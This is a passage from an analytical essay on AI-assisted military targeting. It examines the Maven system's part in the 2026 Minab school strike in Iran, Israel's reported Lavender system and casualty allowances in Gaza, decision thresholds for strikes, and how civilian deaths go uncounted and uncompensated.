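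Finally, the reviewer must be free to reject the machine's advice. Participants in the experiments faced no penalty for doing so. In a headquarters that counts targets struck per day, an analyst who approves a nomination may only have to press a button, while one who rejects it has to explain herself to a busy superior. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders can also require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Choosing less gullible analysts won't correct this, because the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the orders.

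Approval records alone don't show whether reviewers are really free to refuse. If a team approves every nomination for a month, the software may be nearly perfect or the team may have stopped checking. A force could find out which by adding nominations it knows to be false, with a safeguard to stop any strike on them, and counting how many the team approves.

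## What the Iran war of 2026 shows

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to The Washington Institute, more than 13,000 in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says they reached 13,000 within a month. These figures give an average of roughly 340 to 430 targets a day, and Maven was central to the process. Supporters of AI cite this pace, while critics cite a school that American missiles destroyed on the first morning and the fact that the war had still not ended in early December.

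### How a school stayed on the target list

Minab is a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. The naval branch of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, had a compound there. The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school was built on part of the compound's land nearly ten years before the war. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

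Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg and said they could not share everything. The fullest account is in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Hindustan Times, The Free Press Journal and others have retold the story, but they draw on the same interviews, so their agreement adds little certainty.

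In 2019, an American analyst studying possible targets noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a remark. Bloomberg's earlier report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), explains that the analyst's software had no link to the official targeting database, and nobody told military commanders. In the following years, staff reviewed the same building several more times without updating the database. The New York Times had already reported that targeting officials were using images seven years old. An image from 2019 should have shown the football pitch, so either the images were older than that or the people who looked at them did not recognise a school.

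The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found it "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years late, and Pentagon doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for target and no-strike lists. The entry that made the school a possible target would therefore also have kept it off the no-strike list.

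In late February, talks with Iran collapsed and the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's naval branch was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label, along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to minutes.

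According to The Free Press Journal's summary, investigators found that the people involved in targeting remained highly confident that the site was a Guard facility. Nobody has reported that Maven gave the building a confidence figure. The case tests human confidence, which was badly misplaced.

Two further checks could have exposed the mistake. The first was a review by a civilian harm mitigation specialist. Such reviews had become routine before the Pentagon cut the teams, but no specialist reviewed this site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. The second was target vetting, an optional step in which officials look at new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war,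 but it is unclear whether the Minab site went through the full process.

More damagingly, CNN has reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings in their rush to generate targets. Jon Duffy, a retired naval officer, cites the report in the Los Angeles Times. If any of those warnings concerned Minab, the staff had a reason to check again and went ahead anyway.

The missiles hit at around 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials cited by Bloomberg said two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an early legal analysis, reported three missiles and estimated that 170 to 264 pupils were present.

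### Maven's part in the strike

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear where they got this idea. The officials said these staff relied on Maven too much. Palantir denies that its software caused the error and says it is not responsible for the quality of the intelligence or for spotting gaps in it. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

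Both accounts can be true. Software can work as designed and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. In the Minab case, according to the officials, people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Kahn and colleagues' fairly encouraging results with West Point cadets don't extend to this kind of error, because their test didn't include missed warnings.

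Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* bases the claim in its title on its own sources. It argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that, contrary to many early reports, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

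There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. People supplied the wrong label, but Maven's ranking may have helped put the site on the first day's list. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The inquiry examined computer logs that might settle whether Maven influenced the choice of the school, but the Pentagon has not published what the inquiry found in them.

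The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind can flag the age of data and prompt staff to check newer images. On that view, if staff ran Maven on old data without such prompts, they had configured it badly and could have prevented the error. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This gives the argument some support because it shows that such a check was feasible, although it doesn't prove Palantir had promised one before the war.

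The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising a later Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven, more use of public information about civilian activity, and stricter rules for refreshing planned targets. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school and nobody changes the entry, the school could reappear on the next target list.

### Whether slower targeting would have spared the school

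Human analysts had already failed to correct the mistake, although they had about seven years between the 2019 remark and the war and reviewed the building several times when no attack was imminent. A staff without AI would have found the same label in the same database in February. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after similar failures, with no AI involved.

More time would still have given people more chances to notice. The school was a fixed building, so the usual argument for speed, that the target will escape, did not apply. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from responding to an attack, especially when a government starts the operation by choice. Planners did have one reason to hurry, which was to strike many sites before Iran could react. But they could have left a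 doubtful building until the second day.

Thoroughly updating target records takes a long time. When the US began updating several thousand targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical ones alone took more than a year. Checking only for obvious civilian use is much faster. If comparing one target with a recent satellite image and a public map takes ten minutes, a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, which fourteen analysts could finish in one twelve-hour shift. Ambiguous sites would take longer, but this one had play markings that were visible from space. A basic check was therefore probably feasible even on the administration's timetable, with or without AI. Some targeting experts suggest having software compare each target with a service such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

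Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames the pace of operations. He calculates that about 500 targets a day left just under three minutes for each. This figure doesn't show how much attention the Minab school received, because it assumes a single reviewer and because staff had prepared the strike before the bombing began. His claim that nobody checked the old data against the latest satellite images is better supported.

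AI helped planners prepare more than 1,000 targets in days, but it did not mislabel the school. Without AI, they might have had to attack fewer sites or start later. A shorter list might have spared the school, but perhaps not, given how important planners considered the Guard's naval branch. Requiring a recent image of each target before it could go forward would have offered much better protection than removing the software.

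Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors, and that the biggest risk is nobody checking the results afterwards. We can't tell from one strike how often the process failed. Arquilla writes that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks, but he doesn't separate American from Israeli strikes, or wrong targets from damage by bombs aimed at something nearby. Without that information, nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate for the campaign or compare it with the rate for slower targeting.

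### The aftermath of Minab

Estimates of the death toll vary. In March, Just Security reported at least 165 dead and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175. Bloomberg gave nearly 200 in June, but more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children. An Associated Press reconstruction found at least 157 dead, also including 123 children, and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168. Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of this century by child casualties.

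In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It examined the Minab strike and another on the same day in Lamerd, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. It found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target in Minab and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

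Hegseth said in March that "we never target civilians". That statement doesn't address the mission's finding, because a force can fail to verify a target without intending to kill civilians. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. By September, the US had not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that it was an American strike.

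Cooper ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general's team submitted its work in April, and Central Command then began a review. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report back until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

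A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay this for as long as it called the investigation ongoing, as it did in October, when officials were telling reporters that the work had been all but complete for months. The provision would not guarantee that the public sees the report.

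### What the war was for and what it achieved

Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, write that Washington mainly wanted to dismantle Iran's military capabilities and cut its support for allied militias in the region, though American aims shifted over time. Israel wanted more, including an end to Iran's nuclear programme and the destruction of Hizballah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. Cooper says American forces met their military objectives in under forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

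The damage to Iran was severe. The opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders, and American forces then destroyed much of the conventional navy. An American blockade of Iranian ports has since added to the economic pressure. By late November, a dollar cost more than 3 million rials, a record, according to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a regional news roundup.

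But Iran still had enough weapons to attack American forces and ships, and Khamenei's son replaced him. The two governments signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in November that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, were repeatedly attacking Saudi Arabia, which showed that Washington had not cut Iran off from its allies.

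Control of the Strait of Hormuz became the main contest. In early December, Iran's top security official said that the strait would stay closed until the US met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. But it was not fully closed. The US says that more than 4,000 commercial ships have passed through under its protection in recent months, and AVDD reports that the region's oil flows had nearly recovered to pre-war levels in October. Oil flows fell by about 20% in early November, partly because of attacks on ships and partly because of trouble on a Saudi pipeline. A British naval monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships that month. Iran could therefore make the passage dangerous and expensive, but the evidence doesn't support its claim to control the strait.

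Some verdicts on the war go further than these results support. The historian Phillips O'Brien writes in *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now* that the US lost the war in record time and was haggling over the terms of its defeat. Shuker and Milburn wrote in July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. By December there was still no peace, Iran had not obtained its conditions, and Trump was arguing that the blockade made a deal unnecessary. A safer conclusion is that after nine months and more than 13,000 targets, the US had weakened Iran but had not secured the political result it wanted.

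In July, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that his list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. If so, American forces had struck most of their planned targets, but Iran could still fight. Like the body count in Vietnam, the number of targets struck did not show whether the enemy was close to giving up.

Iran had prepared for an attack of this kind. By 2005 its planners had formalised a "mosaic defense", a decentralised command system meant to survive the loss of senior leaders. Shuker and Milburn argue that Iran planned to win by surviving and putting pressure on its opponents, striking the Gulf states and threatening Hormuz. Because command was decentralised, killing commanders quickly was unlikely to defeat this plan.

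### Whether the tactics succeeded

Many commentators have concluded that American forces performed superbly but the administration failed strategically. This conclusion fits almost too neatly with the critics' theory that AI produces local successes that don't add up to strategic success. Duffy disagrees that the forces performed superbly. He credits them with sinking much of Iran's navy and striking thousands of targets with remarkable precision, but argues that tactical performance also includes protecting and supplying one's own forces, and he thinks they did both badly.

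His clearest example is Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone hit an American operations centre on 1 March and killed six soldiers. Duffy says the site lacked overhead protection and a counter-drone system, and that requests for more defences had gone unfilled. Soldiers told CBS News that before the war they had seen intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list. The Army, however, concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent deaths during what it called the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The drone dived almost vertically and no sensor detected it, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). By early December, the Pentagon had counted 23 American service members killed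 and 871 wounded in the war.

A Washington Post investigation cited by Duffy found that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at fifteen American military sites by mid-April. The damage to the naval headquarters in Bahrain was so extensive that its staff moved to Florida.

According to Duffy, by about the fifth month the US had also used nearly half its Tomahawks, 65% of its Patriot interceptors and virtually all of two types of long-range Army missile, and was using them faster than it could replace them. AI may have contributed to part of this shortage. A staff that can prepare targets ten times as fast can use up its missiles sooner, because deliveries don't speed up to match. This doesn't explain the shortage of Patriots, which American forces fired to stop Iranian missiles and aircraft. Nor is there any evidence that AI was the reason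 the soldiers at Port Shuaiba lacked overhead protection.

If Duffy is right, the war supports the critics' theory less than it first appears to. Some failures came from AI-assisted targeting, but others came from shortages and decisions about defences, which could hurt any army.

### How much AI had to do with the outcome

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the most direct argument that AI contributed to the strategic failure. He told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes will bring victory. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is plausible, given Hegseth's statements about speed before the war and the administration's frequent declarations of victory during it. But Feldstein is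 inferring what leaders believed from what they said and did, and a government can boast about target counts in public while privately basing its decisions on something else.

Arquilla argues that strategic air power failed again, even with help from AI. Its earlier failures weaken the case against the software. O'Connor lists Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the US had overwhelming firepower but got less decisive results than it wanted, and notes that American leaders also complained of running out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan. None of those wars depended on a system like Maven, so AI isn't necessary for such a failure, though it could still make one more likely.

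If a bombing campaign would probably have failed anyway, its failure is weak evidence about any one of the tools it used. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign against a country like Iran would fail strategically 70% of the time without AI, and that someone thinks it equally likely that AI raises this to 80% or makes no difference. After seeing one campaign with AI fail, that person should raise the probability that AI is harmful from 50% to only 53% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.7)).

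O'Brien complains that people oversold AI as decisive in both the American bombing of Iran and the Ukrainian attacks on Russia. He still expects AI and autonomous systems to be the future of war. His argument counts against those who blame AI as well as those who promote it, because if AI mattered less than the Pentagon claimed, it is also less likely to explain the failure.

Nobody has shown that AI chose the aims of the war. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of generative AI, reports a diplomat's remark that AI helped with operations but was not good at strategy (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). Marcus adds that such models understand the world poorly, struggle with new situations and flatter their users. These may be good reasons to keep them away from war planning, but the diplomat said only that the US "presumably" used AI in its strategy. We can't conclude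 from the war that AI gave bad strategic advice without evidence that leaders asked for it.

The best-documented strategic mistake of the war was made by people. Shuker and Milburn recount that, according to two officials familiar with the initial planning, the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz and could probably have prevented the closure by placing naval forces there from the outset. The American military had for decades identified the strait as the main risk of a war with Iran, but the administration did not plan for that risk. This counts in favour of experienced judgement as a source of warnings, but it also shows that leaders don't always act on what their experienced staff know.

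Slower, human-led targeting would probably have reduced the number of strikes in the first days, which might have saved some missiles for later but also left more Iranian launchers able to fire. It would not have put ships in the strait or settled what the war was for. The largest difference might have come before the war. If planners had told the White House they needed two more months to prepare the targets, Trump might have accepted a smaller attack or returned to the talks. He might equally have ordered the same attack with less preparation, so this is a guess.

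The table separates these outcomes by how much AI contributed, on the evidence available in early December.

| Outcome | AI's part |
|---|---|
| Wrong label on the Minab school | None shown: people kept the record and did not correct it |
| Nobody catching the error before the strike | A contributing cause, if officials are right that staff relied on Maven to flag it |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Enabled: Maven cut hours of preparation to minutes |
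| Rapid use of attack missiles | Perhaps enabled in part |
| Deaths at Port Shuaiba | None shown |
| No adequate plan to keep Hormuz open | None shown |
| Shifting war aims | None shown |

To prove Feldstein's argument, investigators would need internal government evidence that target counts affected strategic decisions. For example, records might show that officials presented the number of strikes in briefings as proof that Iran was close to giving in, and that the president continued the bombing for that reason. If the records instead showed that he ignored the counts, or heard clear warnings about Hormuz and went ahead anyway, they would point to a failure that better targeting software could not have caused or prevented.

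## Who bears the cost of errors

In air war, the people who decide how sure they need to be before a strike are rarely at risk from it. Most of the people who died because of the mistake in Minab were children, who had no part in keeping the target database, setting the pace of the attack or deciding how much doubt was acceptable.

### Where each error falls

A false positive harms whoever is in the wrongly labelled building, and often the neighbours. A false negative leaves an enemy free to attack, which harms the soldiers and civilians of the side that missed him. A missed warning is the same kind of error on a larger scale. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed up to 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. According to The Washington Post, an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border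 but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Two former senior commanders told the newspaper that the unit's intense focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise, partly because analysts found it harder to get warnings to top commanders. The unit had pushed out several leaders who seemed resistant to AI, so some of its critics may have personal reasons for this view.

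Faster targeting first benefits the commanders who make the decisions. Aviv Kohavi, Israel's recently retired chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. A commander with that many targets can keep up a campaign without a pause. His soldiers and fellow citizens also benefit if the enemy loses its rockets sooner. People who live near the targets get none of the saved time, and they may lose the hours in which somebody would have warned them or rechecked the address.

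Errors that harm civilians can also harm the attacker. In a 2021 New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Captain Bill Urban, then spokesman for US Central Command, calls minimising civilian harm a strategic necessity because extremists use the casualties to recruit. But the recruits may arrive months later, and nobody can trace them to a single attack, so this harm hardly affects an officer's decision to strike.

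### How sure a commander must be

Suppose *p* is the probability that a target is military. *W* is the cost of a wrongful strike, on a target that turns out to be civilian, and *M* is the cost of wrongly holding back from a military one. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding back has an expected cost of *pM*. Striking costs less when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to:

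*p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*)

The earlier comparison of two soldiers' deaths with thirty civilians' deaths was one case of this rule. In the table, *M* is 1 and *W* varies.

| Cost of a wrongful strike (*W*) | Lowest *p* that justifies striking | Wrong strikes per 100 at that *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 |

The rule can also be used to infer how a commander weighs the two harms from his choice. If he strikes at a probability of 87%, he must think a wrongful strike is less than 6.7 times as bad as a missed target (0.87/0.13). Suppose the wrongful strike would kill a family of eight and the missed target would lead to one death on his own side on average. If he counted all lives equally, he would need a probability of at least 8/9, or 89%. At 87%, he can justify the strike only by counting each member of the family as worth less than one of his own people.

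A commander may undercount the harm of a wrongful strike without noticing, because he feels the harm of a missed target much more. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target but he counts only a tenth of its harm, the certainty he requires before striking falls from 99% to about 91%. Fear can lower it further by making a missed target seem worse. After the shock of 7 October, Israel's leaders also feared an invasion from Lebanon. A commander who had considered a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed target, and who now thinks a missed target is ten times as dangerous as before, would lower his threshold from 90% to 47% and so strike people who were more likely than not to be civilians.

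All of this assumes that *p* is a real probability. If the software's figure is badly calibrated, or engineers calibrated it where military targets were much more common than where the commander is using it, he is comparing the wrong number with his threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

The law of armed conflict forbids the commander to use the formula's 47% threshold, because it presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A strike must therefore pass both the formula and the legal test, and the commander's fear of missing a target affects only the formula. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for doubt. American practice, as Khan describes it, requires "reasonable certainty" that a target performs a function for the enemy, and officers can disagree about what that means.

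Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that suspicion scores reverse the presumption of civilian status, because software that rates a whole population creates presumptions about who is a lawful target. But analysts can still presume that a person is a civilian if they treat his score as a lead and require independent evidence that he is a fighter. The presumption is lost once the score alone is enough to put him on a strike list and someone has to find a reason to take him off.

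The formula also leaves out harm to bystanders. A bomb that hits a suspected fighter's home at night may kill his family whether or not he is a fighter. Let *B* be the harm from their deaths. The expected harm from striking is then (1 − *p*)*W* + *B*, and the threshold rises to (*W* + *B*)/(*W* + *M*). With *M* = 1 and *W* = 9, a *B* of 0.5 raises the threshold from 90% to 95%. When *B* equals *M*, the threshold reaches 100%, and no confidence figure can justify the strike because even a strike on a real fighter does as much harm as it prevents.

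### Lavender's reported rules

The war in Gaza shows how much *B* can matter. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published claims by six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that searches records for suspected fighters. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the claims for Fortune. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point it listed up to 37,000 people as potential targets. Officers reportedly knew that it was only 90% accurate but spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. They could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter. *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (Conley, 2024) puts the reported allowance for senior figures at 100. The officers were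 anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number depends on what counts as a mistake. Longreads (2024) quotes +972 as saying that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Human Rights Watch thinks the software learned from examples of suspected militants, then looked for people who resembled them. A person's score could rise for sharing a chat group with a suspect or changing phones repeatedly, which people in a war zone do for many innocent reasons. If the examples included people who were not fighters under the law, the software could match them perfectly and still mark civilians.

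The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike, without a fixed allowance. The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, found by Human Rights Watch, in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but could not inspect it.

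Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that both sides may be partly right, because the military was describing what the tools were for and the officers were describing what units did with them under pressure. He notes that Israel struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, and guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. Each lawyer would then have had almost 17 minutes per target, which is short for a house full of people but much longer than 20 seconds. A former military lawyer replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that a plausible reading of the facts is that Israel used the technology to improve its targeting within the law.

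### How much the rules mattered

Later reporting put more of the responsibility on rules that people had set. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials and dozens of military records. The Washington Post investigated the software separately. The table combines the findings of both investigations.

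| Rule | Before 7 October 2023 | In the first weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians an officer could put at risk in one strike | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Up to 20, even for the lowest-ranking fighters |
| Human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction | Two pieces | One, and in some cases none |
| Warning shots before strikes on certain buildings | Standard | Optional, and rare in practice |

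On 8 October the high command also allowed strikes to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. Officials called the limit a precaution, but a legal scholar told the Times that officers might read it as a quota. The high command dropped the limit two days later.

Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of decisions in seconds, but the Post's findings only partly support that doubt. The Post reports that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, but one source said that at certain times the only confirmation needed was that the target was male. Three officers told the Times that in some units a name's appearance on Lavender was enough confirmation. The military says this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. Practice probably differed between units, which fits both sets of accounts.

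The allowance for bystander deaths could matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose there are 100 strikes on homes, each aimed at a junior fighter and putting 15 bystanders at risk, and ten of the strikes target the wrong man. If all the bystanders and the ten misidentified men die, 1,510 civilians are killed. Perfect software would avoid the ten wrong strikes and cut the total to 1,350. Lowering the allowance to five with the same software would cut it to 510. Fifteen was a limit, not an average, so the real numbers would be lower, but most of the deaths would still come from strikes on correctly identified men.

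For a strike under such a rule, the threshold formula counts 15 bystander deaths, plus the target's death if his label is false. If the label is 90% likely to be correct, striking does less harm than holding back only if each junior fighter left alive would go on to cause about 17 deaths. With three bystanders, the figure is still more than three. Seventeen may be realistic for a man about to launch a rocket at a town, but across 30,000 junior fighters it would mean half a million deaths. A defender of the strikes can object that the law compares civilian harm with military advantage, and that destroying Hamas as an army was worth more than the sum of its members' individual threats. This is a fair point about the law, but it makes the allowance very hard to check, since nobody can say how much killing one more junior fighter contributes to that advantage.

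Officers often didn't know how many bystanders there were. They divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate how many people had left each one, and assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. Suppose 60 people lived in a building before the war, half have left, and 60% of the remaining phones are dead because the power is out. The signals fall to a fifth of their old level, so the estimate is 12 people. That is within the limit of 20 bystanders, but 30 people are inside. Children without phones and people sheltering together make the estimate even less accurate. One strike targeted a man who changed money for a militant group, seven hours after anyone had last checked his location. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

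The software still contributed to the deaths, because they depend on the number of strikes as well as the harm from each. Israel had used up much of its vetted target list within days and then turned to AI for more targets. Without the software, the order of 7 October would have applied to far fewer targets.

The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, shows the effect of the rules for strikes apart from that of the technology. In 2014 the air force telephoned two of his neighbours and fired a warning shot before it bombed the house where he was. Everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 it bombed his siblings' home without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. Israel knew who he was both times. The 2014 warnings carried a risk for Israel, because they let him escape and his group later joined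 the 7 October attack, whereas the 2023 strike shifted the harm to his relatives.

### Why civilian deaths go uncounted

A commander can't weigh *W* properly if his side doesn't know how many civilians it kills. The best-studied example is the American-led air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014.

| Measure | Coalition | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 1,475 | 8,264–13,360 |
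| Incidents behind that figure | 368 | 1,561 |
| Strikes that killed a civilian | 1 in 157 | 1 in 5 |

The first two rows come from Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, which puts the death toll at roughly six to nine times the official one. Airwars relies on local reports and counts some strikes that were only likely the coalition's, but its figure leaves out 784 incidents with conflicting evidence. Much of the gap comes from incidents the coalition never accepted, since Airwars counts over four times as many as the coalition does.

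The figures in the third row come from Democracy Now! (2017), which reports an earlier investigation by Khan and the sociologist Anand Gopal. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the pair examined 103 strikes in one part of northern Iraq. The area may not represent the whole campaign, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Even at 12%, the bottom of that range, the rate would be nearly twenty times the official one.

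Khan later obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments, which show how civilian deaths went uncounted. Investigators often dismissed a report because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage might last only seconds and couldn't show people under roofs. They interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. In many cases, the command that approved the strike also investigated it. After a strike near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016, American forces reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that they had hit houses where families were sheltering and had killed more than 120 villagers.

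These gaps also make any test of targeting software unreliable. Suppose ten in every hundred strikes hit the wrong people, but investigators learn of only one of the ten. Staff who check the software against the records will calculate a success rate of 99% instead of 90%. Israeli officers told the Times that their military rarely tried to count civilian deaths after strikes, which made it almost impossible to tell how well its phone-based estimates worked.

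Even basic casualty totals for the current wars are incomplete. Gaza's health ministry doesn't separate civilians from fighters in its counts, and Israel disputes its figures. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed in Iran between 28 February and 7 April 2026, including 383 children. That total combines deaths from American and Israeli strikes, without a separate count for each force.

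### Acknowledgement and payment

An attacker that acknowledges harming civilians may still not compensate them. The Pentagon accepted 216 of the cases in Khan's documents as credible, but she found fewer than a dozen condolence payments, though many survivors had disabilities that needed expensive treatment. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Captain Urban answered that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, is not in itself a cause for discipline. That is reasonable for one strike, but less convincing for a system in which investigators almost never interviewed a witness, because they could hardly distinguish an honest mistake from a careless one.

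Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If armies assigned blame this way, officers would lean towards holding fire. The career consequences in these cases suggest the opposite. Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200 and championed its AI, said in 2024 that he planned to step down as questions grew over the missed warning. Khan's documents show no sign that anyone was punished for the wrong strikes.

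Britain has been even less open about paying compensation. Some years ago, Common Dreams reported an Airwars finding that the country had not publicly compensated any victim of a British strike against Islamic State and had no clear process for families to apply. In an April 2026 review, the defence ministry admitted that it lacked adequate tools to track and investigate civilian harm, and recommended bringing back ways of making amends.

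The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in al-Qaim, Iraq. In February 2024, he heard noise overhead and stepped outside, where an American missile hit a car beside him and killed him. The strike was one of 85 coordinated attacks that night. The US military acknowledged that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. A senior American official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but when Airwars and The Independent asked whether this one had, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing".

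That answer means that the military can't rule out AI as a cause of al-Rawi's death, can't learn from the case if the software was at fault, and can't include it in an error rate. It doesn't show that AI was the cause, since the car may have been the intended target and al-Rawi a bystander whom no classifier had labelled. Families in Minab have been told less than al-Rawi's, because the Pentagon is still withholding its report. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October about civilian casualties in Iran, and The Straits Times reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would seek to force the release of other civilian-harm investigations as well.

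### Who answers for the software

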